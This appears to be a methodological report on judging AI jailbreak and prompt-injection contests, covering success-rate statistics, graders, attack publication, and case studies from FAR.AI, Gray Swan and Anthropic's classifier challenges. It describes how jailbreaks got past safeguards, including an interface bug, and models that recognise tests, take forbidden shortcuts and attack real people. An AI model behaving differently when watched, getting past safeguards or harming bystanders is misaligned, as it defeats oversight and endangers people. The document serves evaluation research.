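| 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 (Grok 4.5) | 6.3% | 5.0% to 8.0% |
| 18 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1.8% | 1.1% to 2.8% |

The intervals for Grok and Gemini don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to come from luck in drawing the 1,000 jailbreaks. The intervals don't account for grading mistakes or changes to the system during the test.

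When only successful attacks are rerun, counting the first success makes them look more reliable than they are. Suppose attackers send 1,000 different messages, each with a 5 percent chance of working. About 50 will work. If the organiser reruns those 50 once each, only two or three will work again. The developer may conclude that it has fixed the others, even though nothing has changed and they worked the first time by chance. An organiser should therefore estimate an attack's reliability from new runs only, leaving out the success that drew attention to it.

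### Hidden filters, account histories and graders

Someone who tests a chatbot is testing a whole system. One filter may read the request before the model does, another may check the answer, and the developer may monitor the account for weeks. A tester who sees a refusal often can't tell which part of the system caused it. A second tester with a new account might get an answer that the first was refused because their account already had a bad record.

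Testers can record the age and history of each account, the time of each message and the interface they used. They can also repeat a sample of attacks from new accounts if the rules allow it. But only the developer can say which filter blocked a message. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only the ordinary user interface and can't control how the service samples answers or keeps its logs. A developer could release its filter records after a challenge, but this might help attackers, and readers would have to trust the records. The developer could instead let an independent evaluator inspect them and confirm the totals.

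Two graders may also disagree about the same answer. At FAR.AI, staff checked 600 responses by hand, and a second person labelled a fifth of them. The labellers' agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but the labellers were colleagues who had practised on shared examples and discussed their differences. Strangers working only from the written instructions would probably agree less often.

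Timm and colleagues published the instructions and pass marks for their automated graders, so readers can see what counted as a success. The graders run on GPT-5.4-mini, a hosted model that OpenAI could change or retire. The same instructions might then produce different verdicts, on top of the errors FAR.AI has already measured. Keeping the original answers lets someone regrade them later, though the organiser may be unable to publish the dangerous ones.

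Publishing a grader also has a drawback. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer could build the same grader into its product and block every answer the grader marks as harmful. The product would then get a perfect score, even if the grader often missed harmful answers. To guard against this, an organiser can publish one grader for checking and use human graders or an unpublished second grader for the final count.

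### Proving which system answered

Even a well-documented test may concern a system that hardly anyone uses. Gray Swan's contest covered 13 models, and the organisers switched off reasoning in all but three to be fair to models that can't reason. The results may not apply to customers who leave reasoning on. FAR.AI mostly used high reasoning levels but tested the models through plain chat requests, so its results don't cover the same models working as agents. Developers have also entered specially prepared versions of models on public leaderboards.

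Both organisers stated these choices, which lets a reader judge how far the results apply. A full record of the configuration would include:

- the exact model version and the dates of the test;
- the developer's standing instructions to the model;
- the reasoning level, temperature and limit on answer length;
- the filters and account rules in force;
- any tools the model could use.

A written record still depends on the honesty of whoever wrote it. Cai and colleagues discuss a stronger remedy, the *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer chip that can vouch for the program running inside it. In a public challenge, it could work like this:

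1. Before the challenge, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the system, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model's files or settings.
2. The developer loads the system into the protected area, and the hardware calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The hardware signs this fingerprint with a secret key that the developer can't read.
4. Testers check the signature against the chip maker's records and compare the two fingerprints.

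A *zero-knowledge proof* would do something similar with mathematics. It would let the provider prove, without revealing the model, that a particular model produced an answer. Cai and colleagues report that such proofs require a great deal of extra computing for large models. Protected hardware slows the model down much less, but the provider has to own it and agree to use it.

Neither method shows that a system is safe. A proof that covers the model but not the filters leaves out a part that may determine whether an attack works. A proof about the challenge system also doesn't show that customers are buying the same system. To check that, they would need to receive the same fingerprint with their own answers.

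### Publishing attacks or withholding them

The simplest way to make a break repeatable is to publish the attack and the answer it produced, but this is too dangerous for weapons questions. If the tester publishes only a success rate, outsiders can't check whether the answers were harmful, and the developer can dispute the result with little risk of being contradicted.

Organisers have tried several compromises:

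| Arrangement | Example | Who can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private transcripts for the developer | FAR.AI sent them to the affected companies | The company whose model failed | It has a motive to play down the failure |
| Full report on request | FAR.AI offers one to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers | People FAR.AI approves | Unknown researchers and critics may not qualify |
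| Full data for public bodies | Gray Swan gave its data to AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI | Government staff | The public learns only what those bodies choose to report |
| Delayed release | Gray Swan let entrants in its spring 2025 contest share attacks after 30 days | Eventually everyone | The system may have changed, and some answers stay dangerous |
| Test environment with selected attacks | Gray Swan released 95 attacks on an open model | Everyone | Outsiders can't rerun the successful attacks on closed models |

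FAR.AI also sent the companies its full report before publication so they could correct factual errors. This gives developers a fair chance to object and makes it hard for them to claim credibly later that they never saw the evidence.

A delay works well for an ordinary software flaw because the danger mostly ends once people install the fix. It works less well for jailbreaks and prompt injections, because a repair by one developer may leave others exposed. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

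Gray Swan's partial release of its benchmark is more useful for some checks than for others. The full benchmark contains 2,679 successful attacks from the company's contest. Gray Swan published 95 of these, all of which had worked on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but not on any of the closed models. It also released the test environment and offers to run the full benchmark for people who ask.

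Anyone can rerun the 95 attacks on Qwen and check that the environment and scoring behave as described. New attackers can use the same environment to test any model they have access to. But nobody outside the chosen group can rerun the attacks that beat Claude, GPT or Gemini, so readers have to trust the organisers and the institutions that hold the data about the success rates reported for those models. The developers helped design the contest and some of their staff co-wrote the report, so a statement from AISI or CAISI that it had rerun a random sample of the attacks would be useful.

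An organiser can sometimes avoid the conflict by choosing a harmless target. Irarrázaval could publish the whole attack log from the email challenge because the secrets the agent guarded had no value to anyone else. Harmless targets suit claims about hijacked agents, though the published attacks may still work on other people's agents. They are less suitable for claims about weapons, because safeguards trained to detect chemistry questions may respond differently to a harmless stand-in.

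If the transcripts have to stay secret, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of them on the day of the test. The hash reveals nothing about their contents, but a judge who sees the transcripts a year later can use it to confirm that nobody has edited them since. It can't show that the transcripts were genuine originally, so somebody independent should also watch at least one rerun.

### Models that recognise a test

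A repeatable result can still mislead, because the model may recognise the test each time. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one set of alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases whether it was being evaluated. This figure comes from *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, a report on the institute's findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). A model may consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the effect on behaviour needs to be measured separately.

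In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gave little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested affected the results, or whether it made the model look better or worse. Anthropic had examined the model's internal workings and judged that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

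It isn't obvious whether an agent will behave better or worse in a test than in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. A false description of the purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

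In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs of one task, but in only 7 percent when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose is what matters, because the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. peralice calls the work very tentative, and already knew that the task would tempt the model.

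Test recognition matters most for claims about how a model will behave, such as that an agent will respect restrictions or won't cheat when nobody is checking. Good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence for such a claim. Test recognition matters less when somebody reports a jailbreak, because detailed weapons instructions are a safety failure even if the model recognised the test. A null result in a jailbreak challenge falls between these cases. The model may refuse more often because the messages look like a contest, but a separate classifier that judges only the text of each message is less likely to be affected.

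Bad behaviour deserves weight even if the model thought the situation was artificial. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model says it is in a simulation.

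Developers can compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Outside organisers rarely have such records, but they can run the same tasks with and without a line telling the model what the test measures, and publish both rates. A large gap would show that the model's behaviour depends on information about the test's purpose. A small gap would be only mildly reassuring, because the model may have inferred the purpose without the line.

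## Reading a result with few or no successful attacks

Suppose 1,000 attacks on the homework tutor all fail, in a test with a fixed version, a clear threshold and a reliable grader. The tutor may still have a weakness. If one attack in 5,000 works, a test of 1,000 attacks has an 82 percent chance of finding none that work. The organiser therefore can't report a success rate of zero, but can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

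### The 3/n rule

If each attack has the same chance p of working, and the attacks are independent of one another, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 failures, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would end without a success. An organiser who wants 99 percent confidence instead of 95 can replace the 3 with 4.6.

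A few successes raise the limit only moderately:

| Successes in 1,000 attacks | Measured rate | 95 percent upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A single success hardly changes the estimate, even though it refutes a claim that the tutor never fails.

The rule counts only the successes that the grader recognises. If the grader misses a quarter of them, the limit after 1,000 failures rises from 0.3 to 0.4 percent.

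### What a low rate means over many attempts

Real attackers can usually try again. If each attempt has a chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Attempts | If 0.3% of attempts work | If 0.5% of attempts work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 3% | 5% |
| 100 | 26% | 39% |
| 500 | 78% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 99% |

After 1,000 failed attacks and no successes, the true success rate could still be 0.3 percent. The 0.3 percent column shows that an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at that rate will almost certainly succeed. To rule out a chance of success above about 3 percent, the organiser needs roughly 100 times as many failed attempts as the attacker will make.

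This calculation is only a rough guide, because targets differ. In a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injections succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt. The formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63.0 percent, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune and attacks on the other half work 1 percent of the time. The average success rate is still 0.5 percent, but 500 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeed only about half the time, compared with the 92 percent the formula predicts.

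An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts. Multiplying out a published success rate therefore gives neither the worst case nor the best case. The calculation mainly shows that a rate below 1 percent can be high for an agent that strangers can attack hundreds of times.

### Messages, people and ideas

The 3/n rule also assumes that the attacks are independent, and attacks by people rarely are. Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, interviewed an entrant in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest who spent several hours rewording one approach against Claude 3.7 Sonnet without success, then tried a different idea and broke the model in ten minutes. Counting each message in those first hours as a separate attack would have made the model look increasingly secure, even though most of the messages were versions of the same failed idea.

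Automated attackers can get stuck in the same way. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two attack programs against a small model, then retrained the model separately on each program's successful attacks. One program had found 7,132 and the other 4,282. Under the worst of three new attacks, the model trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed in 11. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings. The test was small and used tasks already known to be vulnerable, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four set-ups. Thousands of failed attacks can likewise contain only a few techniques.

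In Gray Swan's later prompt injection contest, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the data, but a reworded copy still counted as a new attempt. They also identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. In four of the groups, all the attacks came from one person.

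An organiser can deal with this by calculating the limit for more than one unit. In an invented example, 200 people send 10,000 messages that use 40 distinct techniques, and no attack succeeds.

| Unit | Number | 95 percent upper limit | What the limit describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 0.03% | Another message much like these |
| People | 200 | 1.5% | Another person from a similar crowd, making a similar effort |
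| Techniques | 40 | 7% | Another technique of the kind these people think of |

The limit for people is usually the most useful, because different people's attempts are more independent than successive messages from one person. But entrants who share tips in a chat group are not fully independent. The limit for techniques is the most relevant to a determined attacker who will keep looking for new ideas, though organisers may disagree about what counts as a separate technique.

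Irarrázaval's email challenge shows how the choice of unit affects a result. None of about 2,000 people got the agent to leak its secret, so the upper limit on the share of people who would succeed is 0.15 percent, or about one in 670. Since these people sent an average of only three emails each, that limit doesn't apply to patient attackers.

### Counting hours

Time is a better measure of effort than the number of messages, because someone who spends an hour thinking and then sends one message has put in more effort than someone who pastes in fifty known tricks. Davies uses the time that AISI's own experts need to break a model. They broke one model in about 10 minutes, using a public attack they already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break a model released six months later. An organiser who had given the same experts one hour with the later model would have reported no successful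 attacks.

How long a successful attack takes depends on the subject of the request as well as the model. AISI's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The hours testers spend attacking a model on one subject therefore can't support a claim about another.

The 3/n rule has an equivalent for time. If a team works for T hours without success, and its chance of success is the same in every hour, the average time to a successful attack is probably at least T/3. Showing that a system takes experts at least seven hours on average would therefore require about 21 expert hours without a successful attack. The assumption of a constant chance is doubtful, since a team may need a day to understand a system before it has any real chance of breaking it. In that case, a short test can make the system look stronger than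 it is.

Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on the experts. But it allows comparisons between systems that eventually fail. At the time of the talk, AISI had broken every model it had tried, so a count of systems broken would have hidden a fortyfold improvement. Gray Swan saw a similar spread in its first contest in September 2024. Kahn reports that attackers often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took them many hours, though usually no more than about a day.

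However many messages, people or hours a test involves, its results don't put a limit on how often untried kinds of attack would succeed. For example, a thousand failed attacks in English don't establish whether attacks in Welsh would fail. Calculating a limit requires assuming that the attacks in the test are a random sample of all the attacks that matter, but entrants try what they know, what the rules allow and what seems likely to win a prize.

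### One contest, four success rates

Most large contests end with some successes, and the headline success rate then depends on what the organisers divide by. In the spring 2025 contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as managing medical records or selling medicines. The organisers added new tasks and agent abilities each week. Entrants either spoke to the agent directly or planted instructions in material it would read. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and entrants could appeal, ultimately to human judges at AISI.

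Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, and Croft's article for Gray Swan give four different figures, or the numbers behind them:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3.4% | Successes divided by all attempts |
| 12.7% | Average success rate, defined by user sessions |
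| 1.47% to 6.49% | Success rates of individual models, according to Croft |
| 100% | Target behaviours that entrants triggered in every model |

The rate per session, 12.7 percent, is higher than the rate per attempt because one session can contain several attempts. If it is a simple ratio, the contest had about 490,000 sessions with an average of 3.7 attempts each. Croft does not say whether its range of rates across models is per session or per attempt. It can't be per session, because the overall rate couldn't be 12.7 percent if no model exceeded 6.49 percent. The range is probably per attempt, since the overall rate per attempt falls within it.

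The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions and planted instructions in 27.1 percent. If the two kinds had counted equally, the average for the same models would have been 16.4 percent. The entrant whom Croft interviewed found planted instructions much harder than direct attacks, despite their higher success rate. People choose which tasks to attempt, so a task's success rate depends partly on who attempts it.

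Zou and colleagues also reran a selection of 4,700 successful attacks. With one attack per behaviour, models misbehaved on 20 to 60 percent of the behaviours. With ten, most models misbehaved on nearly all of them. These rates are much higher than 3.4 percent because the organisers had removed the failed attacks. They measure how often models misbehave when an attacker starts with a collection of attacks that already work on some model.

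### Few successes against a strong model

Dziemian and colleagues published the results of Gray Swan's next large contest in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by trying prompt injections on 13 models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer through its screen. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

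The gap between those two models looks different under other measures:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successes as a share of attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack worked | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Successes when organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude when measured by the share of attempts that succeeded, but not quite three times as vulnerable when measured by the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. A reader who sees only that 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude succeeded might not guess that attackers got through in more than a third of the scenarios.

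An overall success rate of 0.5 percent does not necessarily apply to each scenario. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had had a 0.5 percent chance of working, and attackers had spread their efforts evenly, about 30 of the 37 scenarios should have had at least one successful attack, but only 13 did. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much safer than others. A company deploying an agent needs to know which scenarios failed, because the average rate may not match the rate in any single scenario.

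The right denominator depends on the decision. The share of attempts that succeeded suits a user worried about a single malicious email from a fairly skilled stranger. The share of scenarios with a successful attack is better for a bank that wants to know whether a determined group can trigger one particular payment. The rerun is more useful to a developer worried about copied attacks.

Even when few attacks succeed against a strong model, those few deserve close attention because they can threaten many other systems. The organisers' selection included 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44 and 81 percent of these succeeded on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same pattern and reports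 that entrants found at least one successful attack against every model.

The contest's success rates describe the models rather than the complete products, because the organisers asked companies to switch off any additional filters. The organisers also judged each attack only once, and many attacks failed when repeated on the same model. With 12,000 attempts, chance has little effect on the overall rate, but a single success in a scenario may not be repeatable.

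Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest should provide newer figures. It added scenarios every week until 2 November, but no results had appeared by early December. Kahn reports that the public contest uses models with their guardrails on. If those guardrails include the filters that the previous contest excluded, a lower success rate would not prove that the models themselves had improved. The smaller pool of able attackers that Gray Swan's chief executive described could also lower the rate. The organisers could make a fair comparison by rerunning some of the old scenarios and reporting how the strongest returning entrants did.

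### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

The FAR.AI leaderboard of July 2026 expresses its results, including the null results, in dollars. To save money, Timm and colleagues tested their 1,000 random and 500 expert-designed jailbreaks on each model in three stages:

1. Each jailbreak faced eight forbidden requests in each of five subjects, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.
2. If it worked on at least half the requests in a subject, it faced 24 new ones.
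3. If it worked on at least half of those, it faced the full set of 72 and counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports several hundred thousand prompts in total. But for the random search, FAR.AI counts 1,000 trials per model because it was looking for reusable techniques. This avoids the mistake of treating every message as a separate trial.

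Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each "broke for under $300", according to the announcement. FAR.AI got these figures by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gave $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to pay for enough tests to be sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tests candidates one by one and stops at the first confirmed success. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the different methods give very different prices:

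| Method | Price |
|---|---|
| Figure in the announcement, apparently average spending per jailbreak found | $24 |
| Attacker who screens each candidate on 8 requests and fully tests only the promising ones | $206 |
| Attacker who tests every candidate on 103 requests | $954 |

All three prices are low enough to support FAR.AI's main point about Grok. Gemini cost the screening attacker between $307 and $581 in the four subjects where it failed, so the "under $300" figure depends on the method.

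FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For these models it estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,200. The estimate uses the 3/n rule:

1. None of the 1,000 random candidates worked. With 95 percent confidence, at most 2.996 in 1,000 candidates of this kind are universal jailbreaks. (This is the 3 in the 3/n rule before rounding.)
2. At that rate, an attacker would have to test an average of 1,000 ÷ 2.996 ≈ 334 candidates to find one.
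3. The lower bound is 334 times the cost of testing a candidate. FAR.AI's total of $14,200 implies a cost of about $42.50 each.

The result is a limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker would pay less. If 0.3 percent of candidates work, one attacker in ten will find a jailbreak within about 35 candidates, for roughly $1,500. The price also applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

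The dollar figure is unreliable. Under the published formula, the cost depends on the model's price and on how many requests the attacker sends for each candidate. Someone who drops a hopeless candidate after 8 requests should spend about a thirteenth as much as someone who always sends 103. Yet Timm and colleagues list the same $14,200 for both attackers, and for every model and subject in which they found nothing. If $42.50 pays for the full 103 requests, the limit for the attacker who drops hopeless candidates early would be nearer $1,100. The ranking of the models is more reliable because it stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

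A high price per jailbreak doesn't mean that few jailbreaks exist. FAR.AI's building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. If 0.1 percent of them worked, there would be more than 100,000 universal jailbreaks, and a random sample of 1,000 combinations would still have a 37 percent chance of missing them all. If no combination in such a sample worked, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3 percent. But that limit applies only to combinations built from the same 23 core strategies, so an attack using a strategy that nobody included could still work.

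An attacker's skill can also change how many attempts it takes to find a successful attack. About 6 percent of the random candidates were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2 and 46 percent. The expert's failure to find any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore stronger evidence than the failure of the random search, although it depends on one person's ideas. The 3/n rule doesn't apply in the same way to the expert's 500 attempts, because the expert did not choose them at random.

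The most serious gap is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues write that such methods can be "particularly effective against the most robust targets" but cost much more to run. An attacker will use whichever method is cheapest, so leaving one out can only make a system look more expensive to break. The $14,200 is a lower bound only for someone who picks fixed attacks at random from FAR.AI's collection, and breaking Claude Fable 5 could cost less. An unclaimed reward of the kind Schechter proposed at least lets attackers choose their method.

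Grading also adds some uncertainty. FAR.AI's staff first labelled five answers from GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, as real jailbreaks that the automated graders had missed. In a second review, without seeing the earlier verdicts, reviewers decided that all five attempts had failed. That left no real jailbreaks among the 200 answers they had checked from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The automated graders' error rates therefore come from weaker models, and nobody knows how often these graders would miss a jailbreak from a stronger model.

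FAR.AI acknowledges the main limits in its announcement, stating that the $14,000 figure is "not a certificate of safety" and that the models held only against the attacks it ran. A newspaper that reports "$14,000 to break Claude" would be misrepresenting a limit on one kind of search as the market price of a successful attack.

### How to state a null result

A careful statement of the result lets readers decide which attackers it covers. Besides the version, dates and threshold, it should include the number of people, their skill, the time they had, the number of distinct techniques, the best partial success and the methods left out. It should also report how the same people did against a weaker system, as a positive control.

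The school could describe a null result for its tutor like this:

> From 1 March to 30 April, 60 pupils each spent ten hours attacking version 2.1 of the tutor through ordinary school accounts. They used 45 distinct techniques. None produced passing essays on more than 15 of the 20 set titles, and the best worked on six. Under the same conditions, 54 of the 60 had broken version 1.0. If other pupils have similar skill and work independently, we are 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of them would break version 2.1 in ten hours. We did not test automated attacks, groups working together or attackers with inside access.

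The 5 percent comes from dividing 3 by the 60 pupils. Dividing by the 9,000 messages the school may have logged would give a limit of 0.03 percent for a single message, but the school's claim is about a pupil with ten hours. Even a 5 percent limit would allow as many as 50 successful pupils in a school of 1,000, and one of them could share the technique with everyone else. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the school would need about 300 pupils to try and fail.

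## A worked case: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, Anthropic has repeatedly had outsiders attack its Constitutional Classifiers, and it has reported successful attacks as well as tests that found none. The system changed between tests, so readers have to match each result to the version tested. In the early versions, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer as it was generated.

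When Anthropic announced the method on 3 February 2025, Sharma and colleagues wrote that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak. They believed the few that got through would take far more effort to find, but did not say how much more.

### The invited bounty on a prototype

About 800 people applied to join the 2024 bounty. Anthropic invited 405 of them and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and set off the classifiers at least three times. For two months they tried to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. None of the 113 reports submitted showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave.

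The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's announcement is a cautious figure. Sharma and colleagues estimated the time from usage logs and adjusted it using participants' self-reported hours. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though they warn that participants may have overstated their hours. The average estimate works out to about 26 hours per active participant.

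The terms helped the attackers in some ways. Anthropic described the system's design to them, and for most of the programme they could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. But the company paid the full amount for answers with half the detail, so nobody had a financial reason to look for better ones. It paid out $95,000 in total, almost $3,000 of it for surveys about working hours and the rest to people who had got some of the answers.

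One report did seem to include answers to all ten questions. The researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which could send up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after a classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count it as a universal jailbreak. Excluding it is fair if the claim is only about the classifiers, but an attacker faces the whole system, which failed in this case.

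The choice of questions also affected the result. Only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. If all ten questions had been like the easiest one, someone might well have won.

The prototype's refusal rate of about 44 percent made it unfit for sale. The researchers had deliberately set it to favour robustness, and this strictness probably stopped some attacks that a usable version would have let through. The bounty is therefore good evidence that classifiers can withstand nearly 200 motivated people for two months if the developer accepts a refusal rate too high for a commercial product. It left open how well a usable version would perform.

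To measure how much the classifiers helped, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the participants' messages against several systems. About 14 percent worked against Claude with only its ordinary safety training, compared with 0.5 percent when both classifiers were running. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16 percent of the messages, probably because participants had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer dangerous. The comparison is useful, but people attacking an unguarded model would have written different messages.

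### An automated test of a revised version

Anthropic then built a cheaper system with smaller classifiers. It guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with 10,000 automatically generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

The classifiers increased computation by 23.7 percent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The difference was 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance, so the true increase could be somewhat larger or close to zero.

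None of the 183 people in the bounty had attacked this version. The technology site VentureBeat made the two versions easy to confuse by describing the automated test and then presenting the bounty as a further test of the same classifiers.

The low refusal figure also depends on the narrower subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the bounty's full range of weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of Claude.ai traffic. This version resisted the replayed bounty messages better than the prototype had, but the researchers note that nobody had written those messages to attack it.

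For the automated test, the researchers removed attacks that failed even against a model without safeguards, so that weak attacks would not inflate the classifiers' score. They also set aside 5,681 attacks built from techniques not used in the classifiers' training. If the 4.4 percent applies to the full 10,000, about 440 attacks worked, although no single technique got the model to answer all ten of the test's questions. On this evidence, the revised version could stop most known attacks with tolerable drawbacks, but the test was static, so Anthropic still needed people to attack it.

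### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Sharma and colleagues reported two sets of turnout figures, with the larger totals in a footnote. The percentages in the last row are calculated from their figures.

| | People who passed at least one level | Everyone who tried |
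|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 339 | 13,960 |
| Messages | Over 300,000 | Over 800,000 |
| Estimated hours | About 3,700 | Over 10,000 |
| Share who passed all eight levels | 1.2% | 0.03% |

The researchers used the smaller group in their main results because they wanted to know how the system performed against people with some jailbreaking experience. This was sensible, since many of the 13,960 were probably just curious. But the filter also removes any expert who got stuck on the first level, and the classifiers stopped those people most completely. The 1.2 percent is therefore probably a little higher than the true success rate among skilled attackers.

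Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova won $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Valen Tagliabue won $10,000 for being the first to pass every level. Anthropic also chose to pay the other two, Hunter Senft-Grupp and Andres Aldana, which brought the total to $55,000.

Anthropic judged Senft-Grupp's jailbreak to be borderline universal. HackerOne, which ran the payments, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the remaining two winners had used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic's ruling follows its own definition, but Willison's objection to requiring a universal jailbreak also applies here.

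The challenge was easier than real misuse in two respects. People learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might learn this only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly set them off and fix any weakness it found. The grader's refusals affected about 1 percent of submissions overall and 10 percent on the fourth question, but they were only a small handicap because most people ran it again.

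The short duration favoured the defence. If Anthropic had planned a five-day challenge, it could have announced that hundreds of experienced people had failed to get through. The defence was broken in the next two days, so a null result from a short contest may only mean that the contest ended too soon. Anthropic described the target only as a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the new technique, so the break also can't be matched to a particular refusal rate.

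### Disputes over the software, the pay and the data

On the first day, people found a bug in the challenge's interface that let them move to the next level without jailbreaking the model. VentureBeat named Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, as one of them. By Anthropic's definition, nobody had yet broken the system. In Latent Space's podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), Pliny recalled getting through about four levels before running into the bug.

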